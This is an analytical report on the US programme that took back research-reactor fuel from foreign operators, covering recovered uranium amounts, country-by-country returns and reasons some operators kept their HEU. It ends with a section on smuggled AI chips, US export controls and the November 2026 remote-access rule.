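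At the other extreme, a fuel rod from Romania's TRIGA reactor contains about 44 grams of uranium, and DOE counted each rod as an element. One of Canada's LEU elements contains more than 50 times as much uranium. The number of elements returned is therefore a poor measure of how much uranium came back.

Casks are also a poor measure. DOE had planned for about 30 TRIGA elements in each cask, but shippers fitted in about 89, so TRIGA fuel reached 51% of its planned elements with 17% of its planned casks. DOE had also added 121 casks to its plans since 1996, nearly all for gap material. The cask total would be 42% of the 837 in the original plan. The lowest figure is for ocean voyages, since DOE had allowed for 381 and expected to need no more than about 70.

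### Where the 19.2 tonnes came from

Matos, of Argonne National Laboratory, estimated how much used fuel 104 reactors would have by January 2006. He assumed most would keep running, but he included the fuel in their cores in case an operator decided to shut down. He also included fuel that DOE had approved for urgent relief in 1994, some of which reached the United States before the programme began.

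He expected only 7.4 tonnes of the uranium to be in used fuel or reactor cores by January 1996. The other 11.9 tonnes, or 62%, was in fuel he expected reactors to load over the following ten years, and almost nine-tenths of that was LEU. A reactor that closed early, ran less than expected or stayed on HEU would load less uranium than he projected. Staying on HEU had this effect because an aluminium-based LEU element contained, on average, about four times as much uranium as an HEU one.

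The forecast included fuel whether or not its owner wanted to return it. France accounted for 3.5 tonnes of the forecast and had sent nothing by 2004.

The programme looks much more successful when measured against an earlier forecast. In October 1993 DOE expected up to 15,000 elements from about 28 countries, and the 12,562 elements it later expected by 2029 are 84% of that. Matos had raised the 1993 figure partly because more operators had expressed interest, and partly because he added the fuel in reactor cores and three more years of operation. The 6.99 tonnes of uranium is also 95% of the amount Matos expected to exist in January 1996, although much of it is different fuel.

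### How much of the HEU came back?

GAO reported in 2004 that DOE had recovered 914 kilograms of HEU. That is 18% of the 5,000 kilograms eligible, but this understates the recovery because 914 kilograms is the weight left after reactors had burned some of the uranium. The fairer figure for 2004 is 25%, which compares the recovered uranium's weight before use, 1,159 kilograms, with Matos's forecast of 4,610 kilograms of HEU in fuel, also a weight before use.

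DOE's Inspector General had forecast that February that about half of the eligible HEU would come back. The latest total for this programme alone is 1,340 kilograms, as of March 2017. Galan and Jackson do not say whether this is the weight before or after use, but it is probably after. NNSA (2008) put the total at just over 1,190 kilograms in October 2008, only about 31 kilograms more than the before-use figure for 2004, even though it had received 52 kilograms in the previous year alone.

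If 1,340 kilograms is the weight after use, and the fuel had lost the same proportion as in 2004, it weighed about 1,700 kilograms when new, or 37% of Matos's forecast. So by 2017 the programme had recovered between 27% and 37% of the HEU.

Canada's later shipments would not bring the total to half, because DOE expected all the Canadian fuel it would receive by 2029 to contain only 0.24 tonnes of uranium. That figure excludes the HEU left over from Canada's isotope production.

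### Returns by country

GAO's 2004 figures show what each country had returned by then. The last column gives the HEU that Matos expected each country to have by 2006, measured before use.

| Country | HEU returned (kg) | LEU returned (kg) | HEU forecast (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 537 | 298 | 752 |
| Germany | 102 | 301 | 215 |
| Sweden | 47 | 296 | 110 |
| Australia | 34 | 0 | 138 |
| Switzerland | 34 | 73 | 56 |
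| Argentina | 29 | 0 | 53 |
| Italy | 23 | 47 | 21 |
| Netherlands | 21 | 0 | 406 |
| South Korea | 20 | 33 | 25 |
| Canada | 11 | 0 | 625 |
| Chile | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Denmark | 6 | 309 | 15 |
| Romania | 6 | 0 | 39 |
| Brazil | 5 | 62 | 8 |
| Greece | 5 | 0 | 27 |
| Slovenia | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| Spain | 4 | 12 | 10 |
| Taiwan | 4 | 23 | 10 |
| Thailand | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Austria | 3 | 71 | 17 |
| Colombia | 3 | 0 | 2 |
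| Philippines | 3 | 20 | 3 |
| Indonesia | 0 | 206 | 0 |
| Portugal | 0 | 29 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 17 | 4 |
| Uruguay | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Venezuela | 0 | 39 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 1,232 |
| Belgium | 0 | 0 | 730 |
| Iran, Israel, Jamaica, Mexico, Pakistan, South Africa and Turkey | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Total | 914 | 1,887 | 4,610 |

Most of the HEU shortfall came from Belgium, Canada, France and the Netherlands, which accounted for 65% of the forecast but had returned only 32 kilograms in total by 2004. The other countries had returned 882 kilograms, about 55% of what Matos expected them to have. That percentage understates their share because it is based on weights after use. Japan supplied well over half of all the HEU recovered.

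NNSA often measured progress by the number of countries it had cleared of eligible HEU. By October 2008 it had cleared 16 of the 34 countries with US-origin HEU in the programme: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Denmark, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Philippines, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Thailand. That is almost half the countries, but Matos had expected them to have only 12% of the HEU. Although clearing a country with only a few kilograms still removes a target for thieves, the number of countries cleared is a poor measure of how much HEU was left.

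Some of the countries that had no plans in 2004 to return all their HEU later sent at least part of it. GAO's 2015 audit, *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, lists returns between 2010 and 2012 of 12.4 kilograms from Israel, 10.7 from Mexico, 5.8 from South Africa, 5.3 from Turkey, 5 from Japan and 1.2 from Austria. These amounts are small compared with what remained abroad. The audit also lists 11 foreign sites that together held more than 3,500 kilograms of US-origin HEU and that American inspectors had not visited in over 20 years. Some of that HEU may have been outside the programme's scope, like the 12,300 kilograms that DOE's auditors had identified in 2004.

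### The larger total of 7,166 kilograms

Galan and Jackson also write, in their account of the acceptance programme, that by September 2019 their office had removed, or confirmed the disposal of, more than 7,166 kilograms of weapons-usable material. This total must include other work, because the acceptance programme covered only about 5,000 kilograms of HEU. The office also helped return Russian-origin HEU to Russia and removed gap material and plutonium.

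GAO found that NNSA removed 1,581 kilograms of HEU and plutonium worldwide between April 2009 and December 2013. The shipments GAO lists under the US-origin programme add up to only 64 kilograms, or 4% of the total.

The phrase "confirmed the disposal of" is also broad. In 2013 NNSA reported disposing of 1,240 kilograms of HEU in the United Kingdom by verifying that it had been diluted. GAO refused to count it towards NNSA's target because most of the dilution had happened in the 1980s and 1990s, and NNSA's role was unclear.

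Estimates of how many weapons the HEU could make also need care. GAO equated 914 kilograms of HEU with about 20 weapons in 2004, while NNSA equated 1,190 kilograms with more than 45 in 2008. The amount of HEU had grown by 30%, but the estimated number of weapons had more than doubled. GAO based its estimate on the uranium-235 in the fuel, and NNSA did not explain how it reached its figure.

### The pace of returns

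DOE staff reported running totals at conferences. *A Continuing Success* (Mustin, Clapper and Reilly, 2000) listed 2,651 fuel assemblies, 1,091 TRIGA rods and pins, and one small Slowpoke reactor core, which counts as two elements under Matos's method. Later totals come from Messick, Thrower and Wade (2003) and from two papers titled *The United States Foreign Research Reactor (FRR) Spent Nuclear Fuel*, one by Messick, Taylor and Chamberlin (2008) and the other by Messick, Taylor and Niehus (2009). The table combines these totals with figures from GAO, NNSA, and Galan and Jackson.

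| Date | Shipments so far | Elements so far | HEU so far (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 16 | 3,744 | Not given |
| 2003 | 25 | Over 5,500 | Not given |
| 2004 | Not given | Not given | 914 |
| October 2008 | 44 | 8,545 | Over 1,190 |
| November 2009 | 48 | 8,864 | 1,219 |
| March 2017 | 79 | 9,862 | 1,340 |
| September 2019 | 212 | 10,606 | Not given |

Fuel arrived fastest at the start. DOE received more than 800 elements a year until 2000, about 600 a year from 2000 to October 2008, and about 160 a year from then until March 2017. The rate rose to about 300 a year as the 2019 deadline approached.

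In December 2004, DOE said it had received about 35% of the fuel it expected, which does not match these totals. The 2003 total of 5,500 elements was about 24% of the plan, and the uranium returned by 2004 was about 15%. DOE may have been comparing its receipts with what it had expected to receive by that date.

The ten-year extension added little to the total. By November 2009, six months after the original deadline, DOE had received 84% of the elements and 91% of the HEU shown in the latest totals. Some of the later fuel might have come sooner without the extension. Messick and colleagues complained in 2009 that some operators were cancelling or postponing shipments to put off the cost.

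The number of shipments, by contrast, rose by 133 between March 2017 and September 2019, more than in the previous two decades combined. Those shipments brought only 744 elements, or about six each, compared with 125 before. Canada is the likely reason, because DOE planned to bring Canadian fuel by truck, one cask per truck, and leftovers from isotope production would add shipments but no elements.

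### How many countries took part?

In October 2019, Galan and Jackson counted 31 countries and Taiwan that had returned fuel. The Department of Energy had given a figure of 35 countries that April. Neither published a list, but records of individual returns suggest a total of 33, counting Taiwan. GAO's 2004 table includes 27 of them. The other six are Israel, Mexico, South Africa and Turkey, which sent fuel between 2010 and 2012, Jamaica, which sent it in 2015, and Peru, which sent it in 2017.

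The figure of 35 may include Belgium and France, which sent unused HEU to the United States as gap material between 2010 and 2013. Galan and Jackson's total is 32 rather than 33, perhaps because they did not update it after Peru's shipment. They had already counted 32 countries in March 2017.

If the count of 33 countries is right, about 80% of the 41 eligible countries returned something under the original rules. The eight that did not were Bangladesh, Belgium, Finland, France, Iran, Malaysia, Pakistan and Zaire. Belgium and France were by far the most important of these, because Matos had expected them to have 43% of the HEU.

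## Why did some operators keep their fuel?

Most operators who kept their HEU were still using it and either could not or did not want to pay for LEU fuel to replace it. Some had another way to dispose of it, and in Iran and Pakistan the obstacle was political. In November 2004, GAO reported that 11 countries had no plan to return all their American HEU. Eight of them have since returned at least some of it, four of them once they had new fuel or a firm promise of it.

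### The eleven countries

The United States had exported HEU to 34 of the programme's countries. By 2004, 11 had returned all of it, and another 12 had signed contracts to return the rest or were making their own arrangements to dispose of it. The table shows what has happened in the other 11 up to the present.

| Country | Position in 2004 | What happened next | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | One HEU reactor closed, another partly converted | Last 1.2 kg returned in December 2012 | US promise of new fuel |
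| Indonesia | Still using HEU to make isotopes | No HEU left by 2021 | Unclear |
| Iran | Reactor converted, HEU kept | About 6 kg still there in 2020 | Nothing |
| Israel | No plan to convert | 102 used assemblies returned in January 2010; reactor still on HEU | Unclear |
| Jamaica | HEU core good for perhaps 20 more years | Core returned in 2015 | New fuel and help with conversion |
| Japan | Two reactors with no plan to convert | Kyoto University's converted in 2024 and 2025 | Newly developed fuel |
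| Mexico | Willing to convert, but no money | 10.8 kg returned by March 2012 | New fuel at US and Canadian expense |
| Pakistan | Reactor converted, HEU kept | Probably still has about 17 kg | Nothing |
| South Africa | Considering conversion | 6.3 kg returned in August 2011 | Conversion in 2008 |
| South Korea | Reactor closed, unused HEU kept | No eligible HEU left by October 2008 | Unclear |
| Turkey | Partly converted, short of LEU fuel | 5.4 kg returned in January 2010 | Arrival of new fuel |

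GAO's account of why operators refused is largely second-hand. GAO used DOE's records and interviewed the Jamaican operator, but for the other ten countries it relied mostly on American officials. It also interviewed reactor operators in Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania and Ukraine, but none of these was among the 11 countries. It gave no reason for South Korea. Operators and diplomats have left fuller accounts of the Jamaican, Mexican and Turkish cases.

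GAO also counted only American HEU, so it left out the HEU that Britain had supplied to Venezuela. Venezuela had 13.5 kilograms of this uranium, enriched to just above 20% (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *HEU removed from Venezuela*, 2026), which was more than Mexico had.

### Fuel that would last for decades

The United States could put pressure on operators who used a lot of fuel. HFR Petten, a Dutch reactor, used 38 kilograms of HEU a year, so its operator regularly needed new fuel and somewhere to send the old. A 1992 US law let regulators approve HEU exports only to operators who agreed to convert once a suitable LEU fuel existed. DOE took back spent fuel on a similar condition. Petten's operator agreed to convert, and in July 2004 GAO credited the two policies for this.

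Neither policy affected an operator that used hardly any fuel. The University of the West Indies had run Jamaica's research reactor since 1984 on a single core containing about 1 kilogram of HEU, and had never discharged a spent element. It told GAO that LEU would improve the reactor's performance but that the new fuel would cost $1.5 million, more than it could afford. It planned to keep using the HEU for possibly 20 more years.

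The core could have lasted longer than that. About eight years later, Preston and Grant calculated in *The status of HEU to LEU core conversion activities* that it had used only about half its life. It could run for another 14 years, and for 15 more after that if the operator added more beryllium, a metal that reflects neutrons back into the core.

Mexico was in a similar position, with enough HEU for many years and no money to convert. Some operators in France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had no plans to convert because their reactors had lifetime cores.

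Six American universities also still ran reactors on HEU, although a suitable LEU fuel existed. Federal rules required them to convert only if the government provided the money, which DOE put at $5 million to $10 million per reactor, and DOE had not made this a priority. Yet it expected foreign operators to buy their own LEU fuel, which was the main cost of conversion.

DOE offered better terms to operators with Russian-origin HEU than to those with US-origin HEU. Its policy allowed it to buy them LEU fuel if they returned their HEU to Russia, and it had spent $4 million on fuel for a Romanian reactor under this arrangement. DOE officials told GAO that they were considering a change. They had evidently made it by October 2008, when NNSA (2008) announced that it had paid to convert a reactor in Argentina.

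### Turkey waits for its new fuel

According to the U.S. Embassy in Ankara's *Conversion of Cekmece Research Reactor and Return of Spent Fuel* (2005), officials from DOE and the State Department went to Turkey in January 2005 to propose a shared shipment that September with Austria, Greece and Israel. They explained that Turkey would pay neither the shipping costs nor DOE's fee.

The Turkish Atomic Energy Authority agreed in principle to give up its HEU fuel. But it wanted to keep its TR-2 reactor running and planned to double its power, and the partly used HEU could fuel the reactor for some time. The authority therefore asked for LEU to replace the uranium-235 it would lose, and wanted it delivered before the old fuel left. Its president also asked to keep one unused HEU assembly, containing about 280 grams.

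Turkey received its new French-made LEU fuel in November 2009, and the HEU left the reactor site on 14 December, according to World Nuclear News' *Final HEU return from Turkey*. DOE's offer of a free return had been open throughout the previous five years. Work to strengthen the reactor against earthquakes and the need to let some of the fuel cool may have added to the delay, but the timing fits what the authority had asked for. It is unclear who paid for the new fuel. Turkey had a credit at the Y-12 complex worth about 21 kilograms of LEU, which may have covered some of it.

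The shipment contained 29 assemblies, and a small amount of HEU apparently stayed behind, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Almost all HEU removed from Turkey* (2010). The American visitors had counted 30 assemblies in 2005, so the missing one may be the one the authority's president had asked to keep.

### Mexico insists on an exchange

In April 2010, the leaders of Mexico, the United States and Canada announced that they would convert Mexico's TRIGA reactor. DOE offered from the start to finance the whole project, and Canada also contributed. The negotiations were still difficult, as Mota (2012) explains in *Negotiation Experience in the Fuel Conversion for the TRIGA Reactor in Mexico*. Mota headed a department at the institute that runs the reactor.

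Under Mexican law, all nuclear fuel in the country belongs to the nation, whoever supplied it. An official who gave it away on poor terms could be committing an offence. Mexico therefore wanted to exchange its HEU for LEU with at least the same estimated cost, uranium-235 content and remaining service life.

The United States agreed to supply Mexico with about 113 kilograms of LEU in exchange for 10.8 kilograms of HEU, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States to remove HEU from Mexico* (2011). The HEU was enriched to about 70%, so Mexico gave up at most 7.6 kilograms of uranium-235. If the LEU was enriched to just under 20%, Mexico received about 22 kilograms of uranium-235. At that enrichment, about 38 kilograms of LEU would have matched the uranium-235 Mexico gave up, so one of the other two measures presumably set the amount.

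Mexico also avoided making new nuclear commitments to individual countries. It asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, to act as a go-between. The agency was reluctant at first because it did not want to be drawn into a commercial dispute.

The standard American terms would have required Mexico to return the new LEU if Mexico broke certain conditions. Mexican negotiators could not accept this, because Mexican law does not recognise fuel as foreign in origin once it is in the country. The two sides agreed that the United States would make any request for the fuel's return through the IAEA, and that they would then consult each other. They also agreed that both countries would have to report on the fuel, so Mexico could ask what had happened to its HEU.

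None of this satisfied the union of Mexican nuclear workers. It argued that a one-for-one exchange of HEU elements for LEU ones would be a loss to the nation, and said it would accept the exchange only if the institute received money for a new, much larger reactor. Mexico completed the conversion in March 2012 without meeting that demand. The union's objection helps to explain why Mexico's negotiators needed a deal that looked favourable by every measure.

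### Jamaica and Austria

GAO listed Jamaica as having no plans to convert its reactor, but according to Preston and Grant, who work at the centre that runs it, Jamaica decided in 2003 to look into conversion. In 2009 Jamaica formally asked the United States to help pay for the conversion and take back the spent fuel. The United States then agreed to supply an LEU core through the IAEA.

That solved the funding problem, but Jamaica had no nuclear regulator or suitable law. Its cabinet assigned responsibility for radiation safety to a ministry in 2011, and parliament passed a nuclear safety law in July 2015. The operator completed the conversion a few months later, about a year behind its original schedule. According to the IAEA's *International Security Strengthens as Caribbean Becomes Free of Highly Enriched Uranium*, the conversion doubled the reactor's capacity for use. Jamaica thus exchanged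 a working core for a better one at little cost to itself.

In 2004, an Austrian university wanted to return its HEU but could not afford the transport. DOE hoped to reduce the cost by adding the fuel to a Greek or Turkish shipment. The fuel probably came from the Austrian reactor that had already closed. The TRIGA reactor in Vienna was still running on a mixture of HEU and LEU, and its operator had not decided whether to finish converting to LEU.

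In September 2011 the United States agreed to help supply the LEU the Vienna reactor needed, and Austria agreed to return its last 1.2 kilograms of HEU by the end of 2013. The fuel left a year early, according to an NNSA announcement in the Los Alamos Daily Post. The two sides timed the work to interrupt research and training as little as possible.

### South Africa and Japan

South Africa had less reason to keep its American fuel. The United States had supplied about 33 kilograms of HEU fuel for the SAFARI-1 reactor between 1965 and 1975, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019). By 2004 that fuel was decades old, and the reactor was presumably running on South African HEU. But DOE generally refused fuel from operators who could convert their reactors and had not agreed to, and South Africa was still considering whether to convert.

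South Africa's SAFARI-1 reactor converted in 2008, in cooperation with NNSA, and 6.3 kilograms of its spent US-origin HEU fuel reached Savannah River in August 2011. *Return of SAFARI-1 US origin HEU Fuel (Spent) to Savannah River* (du Bruyn, Herselman and Tillwick, 2011) reports that the fuel was about 30 years old by then and that the US and South African governments had worked on its return for many years. DOE's conversion rule may therefore have kept spent fuel in South Africa that its owner was willing to give up.

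The two Japanese reactors with no plan to convert were probably the Kyoto University Critical Assembly and a small reactor at Kinki University. Both used so little fuel that they did not need to replace it. The Kyoto assembly has three cores, and one switched to standard silicide fuel in 2024. No existing LEU fuel suited the other two cores.

Japan and the United States developed a new uranium-molybdenum fuel for those cores, as NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) describes. A South Korean institute turned the alloy into powder, and the French manufacturer Framatome pressed it and enclosed it in aluminium. The project took about a decade. NNSA reported in December 2025 that the conversion was complete, but the assembly still needed the Japanese regulator's permission to restart.

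NNSA did not mention the Kinki reactor. A 2024 list of countries with HEU, published by RECNA, a nuclear weapons research centre at Nagasaki University, still included Japan. Other Japanese sites have continued to send material back. In March 2022 the United States received 30 kilograms of uranium, including all the HEU from three of these sites, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE sites took shipments of Japanese HEU from reactors in March* (2022).

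Indonesia and South Korea are harder to explain. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, lists Indonesia as cleared of HEU, and Indonesia does not appear in RECNA's *Global Inventory of Highly Enriched Uranium 2021* (2021). It may have diluted its HEU at home or sent it abroad. South Korea gave up its unused HEU within four years of GAO's review, but its reasons are not known.

### Israel, Iran and Pakistan

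Israel's operators told American officials that they were interested in converting their IRR-1 reactor to LEU, but they could not buy the fuel. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree common rules for nuclear exports, did not allow LEU sales to countries like Israel that had not accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities. This rule, which was meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, helped keep IRR-1 running on weapons-usable uranium.

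Israel could still return its reactor's used fuel, and 102 assemblies arrived at Savannah River with the Turkish fuel in January 2010. DOE's 1996 rules did not require conversion if an operator had no suitable LEU fuel or planned to close the reactor, and either exception could have applied to Israel. GAO later put the HEU Israel had returned at 12.4 kilograms (about 27 pounds), far less than the hundreds of pounds in estimates reported by UPI (2011).

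In July 2004, GAO reported that Israel planned to shut down its Soreq reactor but gave no date. However, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Soreq Nuclear Research Center*, last updated no later than April 2026, lists the reactor as operating on 93% enriched American uranium. The organisation estimates that Israel has 22 kilograms of civilian highly enriched uranium.

Iran and Pakistan had both converted their reactors by 2004, so they no longer needed the HEU as fuel. Neither would have paid a fee. American diplomats raised the subject informally, without success. A State Department official told GAO that progress would take a political breakthrough like those that had allowed the removal of HEU from Serbia and Libya.

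No such breakthrough has followed. Iran had about 6 kilograms of irradiated HEU in November 2020, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Chapter 3 Nuclear Security (1) Physical Protection of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*. This is separate from the uranium Iran has enriched itself. The condition of the irradiated HEU is now uncertain because the IAEA (2025) stopped its verification work in Iran when Israel attacked in June 2025.

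The Nuclear Threat Initiative's estimate for Pakistan is 17 kilograms, which it describes as highly uncertain. RECNA estimates that Pakistan has about 3.9 tonnes of HEU in total, so returning the American fuel would remove a possible target for thieves but make almost no difference to Pakistan's weapons programme.

### Countries with another outlet

GAO's 11 countries did not include those arranging their own disposal. Argentina, Belgium, Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom were doing this in 2004, and DOE officials said they supported it. In 1996 DOE had rejected both reprocessing and storage overseas as general policies.

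A Belgian operator was sending its American HEU to France, where the reprocessing plant diluted it to LEU and returned the waste to Belgium for burial. Argentina had agreed to dilute part of its HEU and make it into LEU fuel for its own reactors. In both cases the HEU would no longer be usable in weapons, so the programme's main aim was met even though the fuel never reached South Carolina. However, the Belgian operator did not have to convert its reactor to LEU in return, a drawback DOE had identified in 1996.

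The Netherlands had returned some of its HEU, and in 2003 it completed a national store designed to hold spent fuel for 100 years. Storing HEU does not destroy it, so the benefit depends on how well and how long the Dutch guard it. But a secure store in a stable country is a reasonable alternative to a pool at Savannah River, since DOE had no permanent destination for the fuel either.

These countries hold more material than the 11. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that Belgium has 700 to 727 kilograms of civilian HEU from all sources, and the Netherlands 550 to 650 kilograms. Its estimates for Iran, Israel and Pakistan total 45 kilograms.

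### Was the fee or the fuel the larger obstacle?

For the 11 countries, losing useful fuel was clearly a larger obstacle than the fee, since most of them would not have had to pay one. Jamaica, Mexico and Turkey could have returned their HEU for free, yet all three gave it up only when they had replacement fuel.

Japan offers a useful comparison because all its operators faced the same rates. By 2004, most of them were paying to return their HEU. The two that held out had reactors whose fuel would last almost indefinitely.

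Replacing the fuel could cost far more than returning it. Jamaica needed $1.5 million of new fuel to replace about 1 kilogram of HEU. Countries that returned only HEU had paid DOE an average of about $97,000 per kilogram, so Jamaica's new fuel cost roughly 15 times the typical fee for returning that much HEU. Jamaica is an extreme case because even a very small reactor needs a complete new core, but many of the remaining HEU reactors were also small.

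Transport costs delayed the Austrian university, and sharing a ship was a sensible way to reduce them. There is less evidence that shared shipments changed any operator's mind. DOE offered Turkey a place on a shared shipment in 2005, but Turkey still waited for its LEU. Technical help probably mattered more, since Jamaica had to prepare a safety case and Kyoto needed a fuel that did not yet exist.

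The fee may have mattered more to operators outside GAO's list. If an operator chose reprocessing because DOE was too expensive, it would have counted as having its own means of disposal, so the 11 countries are a poor guide to how many operators the price put off. Belgium's BR2 is a possible example. GAO did not include it among the reactors that could convert to existing LEU fuel, so its operator could have returned HEU without promising to convert. A lower fee might have attracted some of that fuel, but price was not the only consideration. The operator had asked DOE for a guarantee in 1993, and DOE had not replied.

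## Where are exported AI chips now, and what powers exist to get them back?

Companies that buy AI chips usually own them, so an American exporter that wanted its chips back would be asking for other people's property, as the Department of Energy was with the reactor fuel. The United States can restrict where a chip goes next and, since 19 November 2026, which customers a foreign data centre may serve with it. Neither that rule nor the chip-tracking bill before Congress is designed to return chips to the United States. The location of many of the chips is also unclear. The main estimates of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 range from the equivalent of about 200,000 Nvidia H100 processors to 1.6 million.

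### What the United States controls

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run large AI models. It performs huge numbers of simple calculations at once, and data centres link thousands of them. Nvidia, an American company, designs many of the most advanced ones. Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's 8-bit operations per second with those of Nvidia's H100.

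The US government fears what other countries could do with this computing power. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. BIS, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first broad controls on advanced chips on 7 October 2022, as its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts.

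The limits have moved several times since then, so many of the American chips in China arrived legally. For a year Nvidia could sell China the A800 and H800, until the government lowered the performance threshold in October 2023. Gregory Allen, in written testimony to Congress, said that "an enormous number" of them went to China in that time. Nvidia then developed the H20 to comply with the new limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States began requiring a licence for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks computing power.)

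The United States lifted the H20 restrictions that July, but China then limited imports. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security changed its licensing policy again, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December the government was allowing the more powerful H200 into China case by case, although Nvidia had stopped selling it there.

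### How many chips does China have?

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That is about a seventh of the 20 million that leading chip designers have supplied worldwide, by Epoch AI's estimate. But the estimate for China includes chips made there and chips in other countries that Chinese companies use over the internet, so the number of American chips inside China must be well below 2.8 million.

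The worldwide total of AI chips is easier to estimate than the location of each chip. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a sales database built from sources such as financial reports and company disclosures. A company's accounts can show that it sold a chip, but not whether the buyer still has it.

Smuggled chips are even harder to count. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate how many reached China in 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, extended that estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI then built its own model. The table shows the figures from Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% ranges in brackets.

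| Estimate | Years covered | Chips smuggled to China | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Zakaria | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell generation, so its total is higher in H100-equivalents than in chips. The two units are easy to confuse. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate of "over 450,000" smuggled chips, which could be either Epoch AI's number of chips or Zakaria's number of H100-equivalents.

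Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. It began with 12 alleged cases of chips being diverted from the legal supply chain to China, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000.

Epoch AI's other calculation started with the black market inside China. For 2024, it assumed that 38 to 150 dealers each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, made a similar calculation for 2025, and got a median of about 700,000. The published estimate combines the two results, with more weight on the one based on diversion cases.

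The agreement between the three groups is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its black-market calculation. Epoch AI also had to guess how much smuggling is discovered. It chose about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for a range of 10% to 80%.

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power on the diversion list. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers were diverted to China, but the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth there. The other case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000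 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

Chips smuggled into China often appear to pass through Southeast Asia. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, although trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons. C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify direct purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes as another likely route.

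There is good evidence that hundreds of thousands of chips have been smuggled, but there are only rough estimates of the total. Epoch AI's central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock, so most of the chips an exporter might want back are probably with buyers who obtained them legally.

### What can the seller and the government still require?

American export rules still apply to a controlled chip after its sale, whoever holds it. For example, an owner in Malaysia needs a US licence to send the chip to a Chinese company or transfer it to that company's subsidiary in Malaysia. The owner can keep the chip, and the licence requirement doesn't give the United States a claim to own it.

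The government's strongest enforcement tool is cutting off future supplies. BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the alleged front company long before prosecutors announced charges. Nash (2026) reported in November that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms, while federal investigators examined whether companies had illegally rerouted chips. The Senate has also passed a bill to reward people who report smuggling, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026).

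These measures may deter smugglers, but they do not recover chips that have already reached China. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI notes, so a dealer there has no reason under local law to give them up. American officials could not seize them without help from Chinese authorities, who want China to have more computing power.

Sellers can inspect their customers, but an inspection only shows where the chips are that day. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check the installation, yet Epoch AI lists all 2,400 chips as diverted and resold. Nvidia's count at Megaspeed was more useful because someone could compare it with import records, but by then the chips were already missing.

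### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company can use a chip without owning it by renting computing power from a data centre in another country. US rules generally allowed this until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted it with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aimed to stop companies using such arrangements to get around the limits on physical shipments.

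The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the exporter knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that work together as a single system count as one.

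For chips already abroad, the rule matters most when their use changes. If a data centre buys chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if that owner was not the original buyer. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

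That threat should work well on a cloud company that plans to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips, but it is much weaker against one that already has all the chips it needs or buys from smugglers. It also depends on BIS finding out who the customers are, which is difficult when they rent through intermediaries. BIS therefore requires data centres and exporters to investigate who owns and controls their customers.

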